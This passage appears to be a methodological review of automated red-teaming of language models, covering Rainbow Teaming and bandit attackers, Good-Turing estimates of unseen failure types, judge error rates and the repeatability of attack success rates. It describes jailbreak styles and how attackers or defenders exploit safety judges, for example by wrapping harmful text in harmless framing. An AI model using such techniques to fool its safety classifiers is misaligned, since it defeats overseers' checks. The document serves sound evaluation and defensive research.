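Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method by Samvelyan and colleagues, searches for a varied set of attacks. As Ziakas and colleagues describe it, the method fills an archive of prompts that spans attack styles and risk categories. One cell of the archive might hold the best prompt so far for fraud through role play, and another the best for fraud through slang. The search uses MAP-Elites, an algorithm that looks for the best solution of each kind instead of the best overall. A new prompt competes only with the one already in its cell, so a very successful role-play prompt can't replace a mediocre slang prompt.

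Later attackers have adopted parts of this design. Red-Bandit uses Rainbow Teaming's ten attack styles as the arms of its bandit, but again rewards only success. Nasr and colleagues' 2025 search attack keeps its pool of attempts in a similar grid. He, Wang and colleagues used a novelty reward in 2026 that serves the same purpose without a grid.

The number of filled cells is easy to understand, and the empty cells show where the attacker has found nothing. But the count depends on how someone chose the axes. A fictional framing that works on every category of risk fills a whole row even though it is a single weakness, while a cell with several separate weaknesses counts only once. An empty cell may mean that the model is safe there or that the search was poor. Seeking variety also lowers the success rate on any particular request. In a comparison on HarmBench requests that Zymet and colleagues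 reproduce, Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 24.4% against Llama 3 70B, the same as TAP, compared with 67.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo.

### Estimating what is still unseen

Developers can't use any of these measures to decide when to stop testing, because a test that has found 30 types of failure may have found nearly all of them or a small fraction. *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) uses an estimate that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. The estimate is based on the number of types that have appeared exactly once.

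Suppose that an attacker has had n successes, each drawn independently from the same source, and that a success is of type x with probability p(x). A type is still unseen with probability (1 − p(x))ⁿ, so the expected chance that the next success is new is

Σ p(x) (1 − p(x))ⁿ

The expected number of types seen exactly once is Σ n p(x) (1 − p(x))ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this by n gives

Σ p(x) (1 − p(x))ⁿ⁻¹

The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − p(x) in each term, and Bubeck and colleagues show that the difference is never more than 1/n. The chance that the next success is new is therefore about the number of types seen once, divided by the number of successes. If 12 of 200 successes belong to types seen only once, the chance is about 12/200, or 6%. This also makes sense without the algebra, because if you remove one of the 200 successes at random, the chance that its type is missing from the other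 199 is exactly 12/200.

The estimate is rough at this scale. A count of 12 can easily vary by six or seven between tests, so one could claim at best a range of about 3% to 9%. Bubeck and colleagues prove an error bound that holds for any distribution of types, but for 200 successes at 95% confidence it allows an error of up to 36 percentage points.

The estimate also depends on how finely the tester divides failures into types. The cautious bandit's 1,552 successes against Llama 3 70B covered 1,321 requests, so at least 1,090 of those requests succeeded only once. If every request is its own type, the formula gives at least a 70% chance of finding a new type. If the types are the 14 clusters, each with at least 15 members, the formula gives zero. The useful definition lies somewhere between these two, and a developer has to choose it before looking at the estimate.

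Most importantly, the estimate applies only to the current way of sampling. In the invented example at the start of this section, the first strategy has no types seen once after 90 successes, and the formula correctly predicts that it will find nothing more, but the model still has the second strategy's 40 types. Similarly, an attacker that writes only in English can bring its estimate close to zero against a model that fails in a dozen other languages.

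Adaptive sampling also violates the derivation's assumption of independent draws from a fixed distribution. An attacker that follows each success with close variations will soon have seen every type it has found several times, so the estimate falls toward zero because the attacker has stopped looking elsewhere. An attacker rewarded for novelty may produce almost nothing but types seen once until it runs out of new ones, which keeps the estimate high until then. A defender that changes during the test also breaks the assumption.

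Testers can avoid this problem by treating a whole run of an adaptive attacker as a single draw. They start several independent runs, carrying nothing over from one to another, and count the failure types that exactly one run found. The same algebra applies. If ten runs produce 12 such types, an eleventh should find about 1.2 new ones. The estimate is informative only with enough runs, which takes many queries when an attacker uses hundreds on each request.

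### Sending a bandit where new failures are likeliest

Bubeck and colleagues turned the estimate into a bandit rule called Good-UCB. They were working on the security of power grids, where operators have minutes to find as many dangerous faults as possible among more than 100,000 candidates, and each of several sources suggests faults at random from its own distribution. An attack test has the same form if the sources are prompt writers with different strategies and the dangerous faults are types of failure. At each step, Good-UCB picks the source with the highest value of

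Uᵢ / nᵢ + C √(ln(4t) / nᵢ)

where nᵢ is the number of attempts with source i, t is the total number of attempts, and Uᵢ is the number of failure types that source i has exposed exactly once and no other source has exposed at all. The second term is the usual exploration bonus. The first is the Good-Turing estimate per attempt instead of per success, so it takes account of how often the source succeeds as well as how often its successes are new.

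After 100 attempts with each of the two strategies in the example, the first has no types seen exactly once, and the second has about 12. With C = 1/2, the value Bubeck and colleagues used in their main simulation, the bonus is 0.13 for both. Good-UCB scores the first strategy at 0.13 and the second at 0.25, so it chooses the second. Ordinary UCB chooses the first, because its success rate is 0.9 and the second's is 0.2. The value of C matters a great deal, as it does in ordinary UCB. In their first theorem it is about 4.2, which would make the bonus 1.08, much larger than the 0.12 difference between the strategies.

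A search for new failures differs from an ordinary bandit problem because each source has fewer new failures left as the attacker uses it. This makes mistakes less harmful to the search. If the attacker makes ten attempts on a poor source, the good one still has all the failures it had before, so the attacker can catch up later. Any sensible rule for choosing sources eventually finds all the failures they contain, but a good rule finds them sooner.

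That benefit can be large when the sources are unequal. In one simulation, Bubeck and colleagues used seven sources. Interesting items made up 51.2% of the richest, and the share halved with each source down to 0.8%. By their formulas for very large sources, taking the sources in turn needs twice as many draws as an ideal rule before undiscovered interesting items make up no more than 0.8% of any source. They prove that Good-UCB approaches the ideal rule's performance as the sources grow. If all the sources were equally rich, Good-UCB would gain nothing over taking turns.

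These proofs assume that no two sources can find the same thing. Jailbreak strategies probably overlap a good deal, since a role play and a hypothetical framing may exploit the same weakness. In a simulation by Bubeck and colleagues where the sources overlapped and the interesting items were prime numbers, Good-UCB still found them faster than taking turns between sources. But the sources must stay fixed. An attacker that revises its prompts after every reply could not meet that condition, though Red-Bandit's trained prompt writers could if requests were drawn at random.

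### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A test of a few thousand prompts may also miss a known type of failure because it is rare. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses this by sampling many answers to each query and measuring the share that show the failure, called the query's elicitation probability. For many queries this probability is small but not zero, often below 1%. If a query fails once in 200 answers, a test that samples one answer will record it as safe 99.5% of the time, while a thousand samples will show about five failures.

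When a model answers many queries, much of the risk comes from the few most likely to cause a failure. The method therefore studies the failure probability that only 1 in n queries exceeds, which indicates what to expect from the worst of n queries. For 100 queries, this threshold is the 99th percentile. A developer can measure how the threshold rises with n in a small test and extend the trend to the number of queries expected after release. Suppose the threshold is 0.01% for the worst query in 100 and 0.1% for the worst in 1,000. If it keeps rising tenfold with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 will cause a failure 1% of the time.

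The extrapolation holds only if the trend continues beyond the tested queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Ordinary users may roughly meet the second condition. An adaptive attacker searches for the queries most likely to cause a failure, so it can find in a few hundred attempts failures that ordinary traffic would take millions of queries to produce. The forecast also works only for a behaviour that the tester has already named and can detect. Good-Turing estimates instead address whether there are types of failure that nobody has seen yet.

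### What a fixed suite covers

The coverage of a fixed suite doesn't have to be estimated, because anyone can count its prompts before the test begins and see, for example, that it has 40 on fraud and none on stalking. Every model tested gets every prompt, so a model with no failures in a category the suite covers resisted those particular prompts. An adaptive attacker that finds no failures in a category may have made few attempts there, just as Horal and colleagues' planner underused one of its most effective strategies.

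A fixed suite can't find a failure its writers didn't think of, and the harms it lists don't match the model's weaknesses one to one. Two requests on the list may get through for the same reason. A single request may have ten wordings that would work, of which the suite contains one or none.

A test can combine the two approaches by fixing the requests and letting the attacker learn the wording. Zymet and colleagues did this in their HarmBench test, where the bandit could no longer drift toward medical topics. But it moved on after the first success, so it found at most one way past the model's refusals for each request. To find out how many ways there are, a test has to exclude the successes already found and have the attacker use its remaining attempts to look for different ones.

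## Judges, repeatability and comparable results

When attacks rarely succeed, a judge's mistakes can account for most of the successes a test reports. Suppose 2% of an attacker's attempts succeed, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers and misses 10% of harmful ones. Of 1,000 attempts, 20 succeed and the judge catches 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 harmless answers. The test therefore reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 6.7%, but only 27% of the reported successes are real.

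Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and FPR the share of harmless answers that it flags, the expected result is

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

A tester who knows both error rates can solve this for α and recover the true 2%. But the answer is very sensitive to the false positive rate. If the tester estimated that rate at 4% instead of 5%, the answer would be 3.1%, and an estimate of 6% would give 0.8%.

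Grading errors matter more for safer models. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on a public set of human-written prompt injections, human inspection showed that the only reported success was a grading error.

### Different judges, same answers

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 answers that people had already labelled. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags. The last column gives the ASR that each judge would report, calculated from its precision and recall.

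| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The bottom three are small general-purpose models given a short instruction. Gao did not tune that instruction, so better wording or a larger model might have caught more.

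Gao suggests multiplying a reported ASR by the judge's precision. This corrects for false positives but not for harm the judge missed, and it works only if the precision comes from human labels on the same test, as Gao recommends. The HarmBench classifier's scores imply that it flagged about 16% of harmless answers. At that rate, its precision would fall from 0.835 to about 0.11 in a test where only 2% of attempts truly succeed.

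The judge that Horal and colleagues chose for malicious code had a precision of 0.882 and a recall of 0.750. Llama 3.3 70B, which they rejected for this task, had a recall of 0.988 but a precision of only 0.625. These scores imply that the rejected model flagged about 85% of the harmless conversations, compared with about 14% for the chosen one. If two strategies' true success rates differed by 20 percentage points, the measured gap would be less than 3 points with the rejected model and about 12 with the chosen one. The team did use Llama 3.3 70B for malicious explanations, because it did much better on that task. Researchers therefore need to check a judge separately for each kind of harm.

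Ziakas and colleagues used keyword matching on AdvBench and the HarmBench classifier on HarmBench. Keyword matching gives credit even for useless answers, so Red-Bandit's rates can't show which set of requests was harder. Both judges were sensibly kept separate from Llama Guard, which had rewarded the attacker in training. Ziakas and colleagues also excluded GPT-4o's verdicts on AdvBench because it often marked successful attacks as harmless when the answer's style was harmless. A team that drops a judge for this reason should publish human labels that show which judge was wrong.

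Writing a definition of harm into the judge's instructions may not solve the problem. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested 13 judges in five languages and found that they mostly applied the same boundary whatever definition they received.

### Attackers that learn the judge's mistakes

A fixed suite produces false positives at a rate set by its prompts. An adaptive attacker shifts toward prompts that produce more of them, because the judge's verdict is its reward. Suppose that nine of ten strategies are like the opening example, with a true success rate of 2% and a reported rate of 6.7%. The tenth never succeeds, but it elicits long, evasive answers, 20% of which the judge wrongly labels harmful. An attacker that divides its attempts evenly among the ten has a reported success rate of 8.0% and a true rate of 1.8%. If a bandit algorithm settles on the tenth strategy, the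 reported rate rises to 20% and the true rate falls to zero.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that an early version of Rainbow Teaming favoured prompts whose answers a classifier rated as probably unsafe. Some of these prompts had fooled the classifier without jailbreaking the model. The developers switched to a judge that compares answers, which was harder to fool. Nasr and colleagues also report an attack that earned a high score through repetition and revealed nothing about the defence. They advise testers to look at what an attacker is doing as well as its score.

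*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest human check of automated judges. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models and had people rate 6,642 answers that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of these harmful, or 22%. (The paper's text swaps this percentage with the one for the remaining answers.) Four other judges were right only slightly more than half the time on a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers.

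The sample included only answers that the first judge had flagged as unsafe. It left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right, so the result doesn't show that judges in general do no better than chance. It does show that a single flag is weak evidence of an unsafe answer in this kind of test. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks before Schwinn and colleagues corrected for precision and the lowest afterwards.

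Best-of-N is especially exposed to judge errors because it makes so many attempts. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues point out in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) that each extra attempt gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 200, and its errors are independent, an attacker with 800 attempts per request would appear to succeed on 98% of requests against a defender that never fails.

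Missed harm creates the opposite incentive in self-play, because the defender gains when the judge passes a harmful answer as safe. Gao added harmless framing to harmful answers that the judges had caught, leaving the harmful text intact. At least one of four framings changed the verdict in 57% to 100% of cases for the three general-purpose models, but in only 3.4% for the HarmBench classifier. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that WildGuard missed 2% of harmful answers in an ordinary test and all of them when harmless text surrounded the harmful part. WildGuard supplied the rewards for Self-RedTeam, so they would not have discouraged the defender from surrounding harmful text with harmless text, though nothing suggests that it learned to do so.

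Developers can make the reward harder to exploit. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) multiplies the attacker's other scores by a score for faithfulness to the original request, so a prompt that drifts to an easier subject gets almost no reward. OpenAI gave its GPT-Red attacker no reward for attacks that broke the rules of the scenario. In jailbreak training, OpenAI also rejected prompts that already contained the harmful material and only asked the defender to translate or reword it. These checks block only known shortcuts, so someone still has to read a sample of the successful attacks.

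### Why a second run gives a different result

Two runs of the same attacker can differ because the random seed determines the order of requests and the attacker's random choices. A bandit can amplify those differences. Suppose it settles on a strategy that works 60% of the time in 70% of runs, but early bad luck leaves it with one that works 40% of the time in the rest. With 200 attempts per run, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The actual standard deviation between runs is nearly 10 points, because all the attempts in a run share the same early luck. In the simulations by Horal and colleagues, the 200 scored conversations for each planner likewise belong to one run, so a margin of error calculated from them leaves out the variation caused by luck in the probing stage.

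The defender's answers also vary, and its settings affect how much. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 under 49 combinations of settings. The success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest levels of randomness, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose as randomness increased. More requests had a small chance of success, which barely changes the single-attempt rate but makes at least one success in 49 attempts much more likely.

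Small differences in software can substantially change an attack's measured success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B in several ways that a competent researcher might choose. The attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85% with a system prompt and fell to 47% without one. In another test, mishandling the invisible characters that mark spaces reduced GCG's success rate by 28%.

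Companies often update or withdraw commercial models without notice, so the model being tested can change between runs. Schwinn and colleagues tested only open models partly for this reason. The same problem affects an attacker or judge built on a commercial model. If a provider replaces the model that writes the prompts, a later fall in ASR may mean the attacker got worse. A team can check by running the new attacker on a saved copy of the old defender.

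Few of the attacker comparisons report repeated runs. OpenAI ran GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 three times each, from independent starting points, on ten data-theft tasks, and published the average and range. GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easier tasks but stalled on the harder ones. Three runs are much better than one, but a fourth would have an even chance of falling outside their range. In their main tables, Ziakas and colleagues give a single rate with no range for each bandit rule and target, and Horal and colleagues do the same for each planner.

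### Rates from adaptively chosen attempts

Even without judge errors, a bandit's records give biased estimates of how well its strategies work. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that each strategy's average success rate after a fixed number of attempts tends to be too low. Their proof covers greedy and epsilon-greedy rules and a version of UCB, and they extend it to Thompson sampling. The bias arises because the bandit tries a strategy more often after lucky early results, and the extra attempts pull its average back down toward the true rate. After unlucky early results, the bandit tries the strategy less, so its average often stays too low.

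Their smallest example has two strategies and three attempts. The attacker tries each strategy once, then gives the third attempt to the one with the better result, or to the first strategy if they tie. The expected error in the first strategy's average is

−½ μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the true success rates. If both are 50%, the first strategy's recorded rate averages 43.75%.

Averages can also be biased upward. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that this happens when an attacker stops at a success or the tester picks the strategy with the best record. Suppose a strategy works 10% of the time and the attacker repeats it on each request until it succeeds. The success rates on individual requests then average about 26%, because a success on the first attempt counts as 100%. Dividing all successes by all attempts avoids most of this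 error.

A strategy that wins a bandit run is subject to both biases, and the tester usually can't tell which is larger. The simplest solution is to retest the strategy with a number of attempts fixed in advance. The retest needs new requests as well as new attempts, because the strategy may have won only because it suited the requests in the first run. With 200 new requests, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points when the true rate is near 50%.

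### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and the tests must measure those quantities accurately. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition, however many patients it had. Comparisons of attacks often fail the same condition because one attack gets more attempts than another.

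Attack success rates (ASRs) may also not be comparable when the requests differ. For example, Zymet and colleagues' bandit sent each defender a different mix of requests, so its ASRs can't be used to rank the defenders on the same requests.

The second condition fails if the requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities for which an earlier study had reported an ASR above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one request, would be acceptable for two, and was borderline for the other seven.

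Using the same judge throughout is not enough to make a comparison fair if the judge makes different errors on different defenders. In one example, two models each truly fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the expected attack success rate is 46% for one and 60% for the other because the mix of false positives and misses differs. Real judges show this kind of difference. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on 5.3 million answers and found biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% across models.

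Not every test needs a comparable rate. A single confirmed failure gives a developer something to repair, whatever the ASR.

### What fixed suites are good for

A fixed suite automatically satisfies part of the first condition, since every defender gets the same prompts and the same number of attempts. It also reveals regressions, which are failures on prompts that an earlier version resisted. Suppose two versions of a model each fail on 10 of 500 prompts. Both have an ASR of 2%, but if six of the new version's failures are on prompts that the old version resisted, the update has introduced six failures and fixed six others. Two adaptive runs couldn't show this directly, because they would have sent different prompts.

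Rerunning a fixed suite also takes little compute, so a developer can do it after every small change. By Beyer and colleagues' count, PAIR can need 60 answers from the defender and 60 prompts from the attacker's model for each request, while a saved prompt needs one answer. At 500 tokens per text, that is 60,000 generated tokens compared with 500.

Test prompts become outdated, and those in public suites can leak into training data. Beyer and colleagues show that a model trained on prompts from a dataset looks more robust on that dataset or a similar one. They recommend separate sets for training and testing, with new test sets released regularly, perhaps every quarter. New test sets reduce leakage, but developers then have to rerun older models on them to compare those models with newer ones.

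Fixed suites also miss new weaknesses. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in the public set of human-written injections. On other attacks and tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training, its resistance rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Some of those attacks were the strongest GPT-Red had produced, so these results overstate the risk from ordinary attackers, but testing on the public set alone would have found no weaknesses.

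A suite built from one model's failures is unfair to that model in a ranking, just as a specialist attacker is. OpenAI trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine defenders, then tried the attacks that worked on each one against the other eight. Many of these attacks did not transfer well.

### Combining adaptive and fixed tests

Developers can use fixed and adaptive tests together. Suppose a developer randomly splits 600 harmful requests into 300 for discovery and 300 for confirmation. Five independent runs of an adaptive attacker then make 1,000 attempts each on the discovery requests. If the true success rate is 2%, the judge from the opening example flags 335 answers, of which 90 are real failures and 245 are false alarms.

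A second judge checks the flagged answers. If it has the same error rates as the first but makes its errors independently, it keeps 81 real failures and about 12 false alarms, so 87% of the answers it keeps are real failures. If it instead repeats half of the first judge's false alarms, it keeps about 122 of them along with the same 81 real failures, and the share falls to 40%. The second case may be closer to the truth, because Schwinn and colleagues found that judges often agreed on wrong verdicts. People should therefore read the answers the second judge keeps.

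Missed failures are harder to measure. The first judge missed 10 real failures among the 4,665 answers it didn't flag, so a random sample of 300 of those would probably contain one or none. Testing the judge on answers already known to be harmful takes far less work.

The developer then tries the most successful strategy once on each of the 300 confirmation requests. This gives a success rate free of the bandit's biases, after correction for the judge's errors.

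The confirmed attacks become a fixed suite for regression tests. The developer sends each attack several times because the model may answer the same prompt differently each time. An attack that works 30% of the time will usually fail on a single try, but has a 97% chance of working at least once in ten tries. Saved conversations are less reliable than single prompts, since the attacker's later messages may make no sense if the new defender answers the first one differently. The suite also needs harmless requests, or a model that refuses everything will pass.

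After each change to the defence, the developer reruns the suite and starts a new adaptive search with the same budget. The search includes an attacker that was kept out of training. If the saved attacks stop working but the search succeeds as often as before, the change blocked only the known attacks. The developer adds newly confirmed attacks to a new, numbered version of the suite, so that nobody compares results from different versions.

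OpenAI's work on GPT-Red includes most of these elements. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half, kept some tasks out of training, reran the human-written attacks, and had GPT-Red attack each model from GPT-5.3 onwards. The main gap is that the adaptive test was not independent of the training, because GPT-Red supplied the attacks for both.

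### What another team needs to repeat a test

A team can repeat a test only if the report gives:

- the defender's version and the date of the test, with its system prompt, filters, randomness setting, answer length and numerical precision
- the full list of requests, how the team chose them, and which ones it used for discovery and confirmation
- the definition of a failure, the judge's version and instructions, and its error rates on human-labelled answers for each defender and type of attack
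- the attacker's model, instructions and training, the bandit rule with its constants, and what the attacker knew about the defence
- the number of attempts per request, the rule for stopping, and whether the ASR counts attempts or requests
- the number of independent runs, their random seeds and the result of each
- every prompt, answer and verdict, in order

The last item lets others correct problems that the original team didn't notice. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing logs weren't detailed enough. If the prompts are too dangerous to publish, a team can still release the verdicts and attempt numbers, and share the text only with researchers who need to check it.
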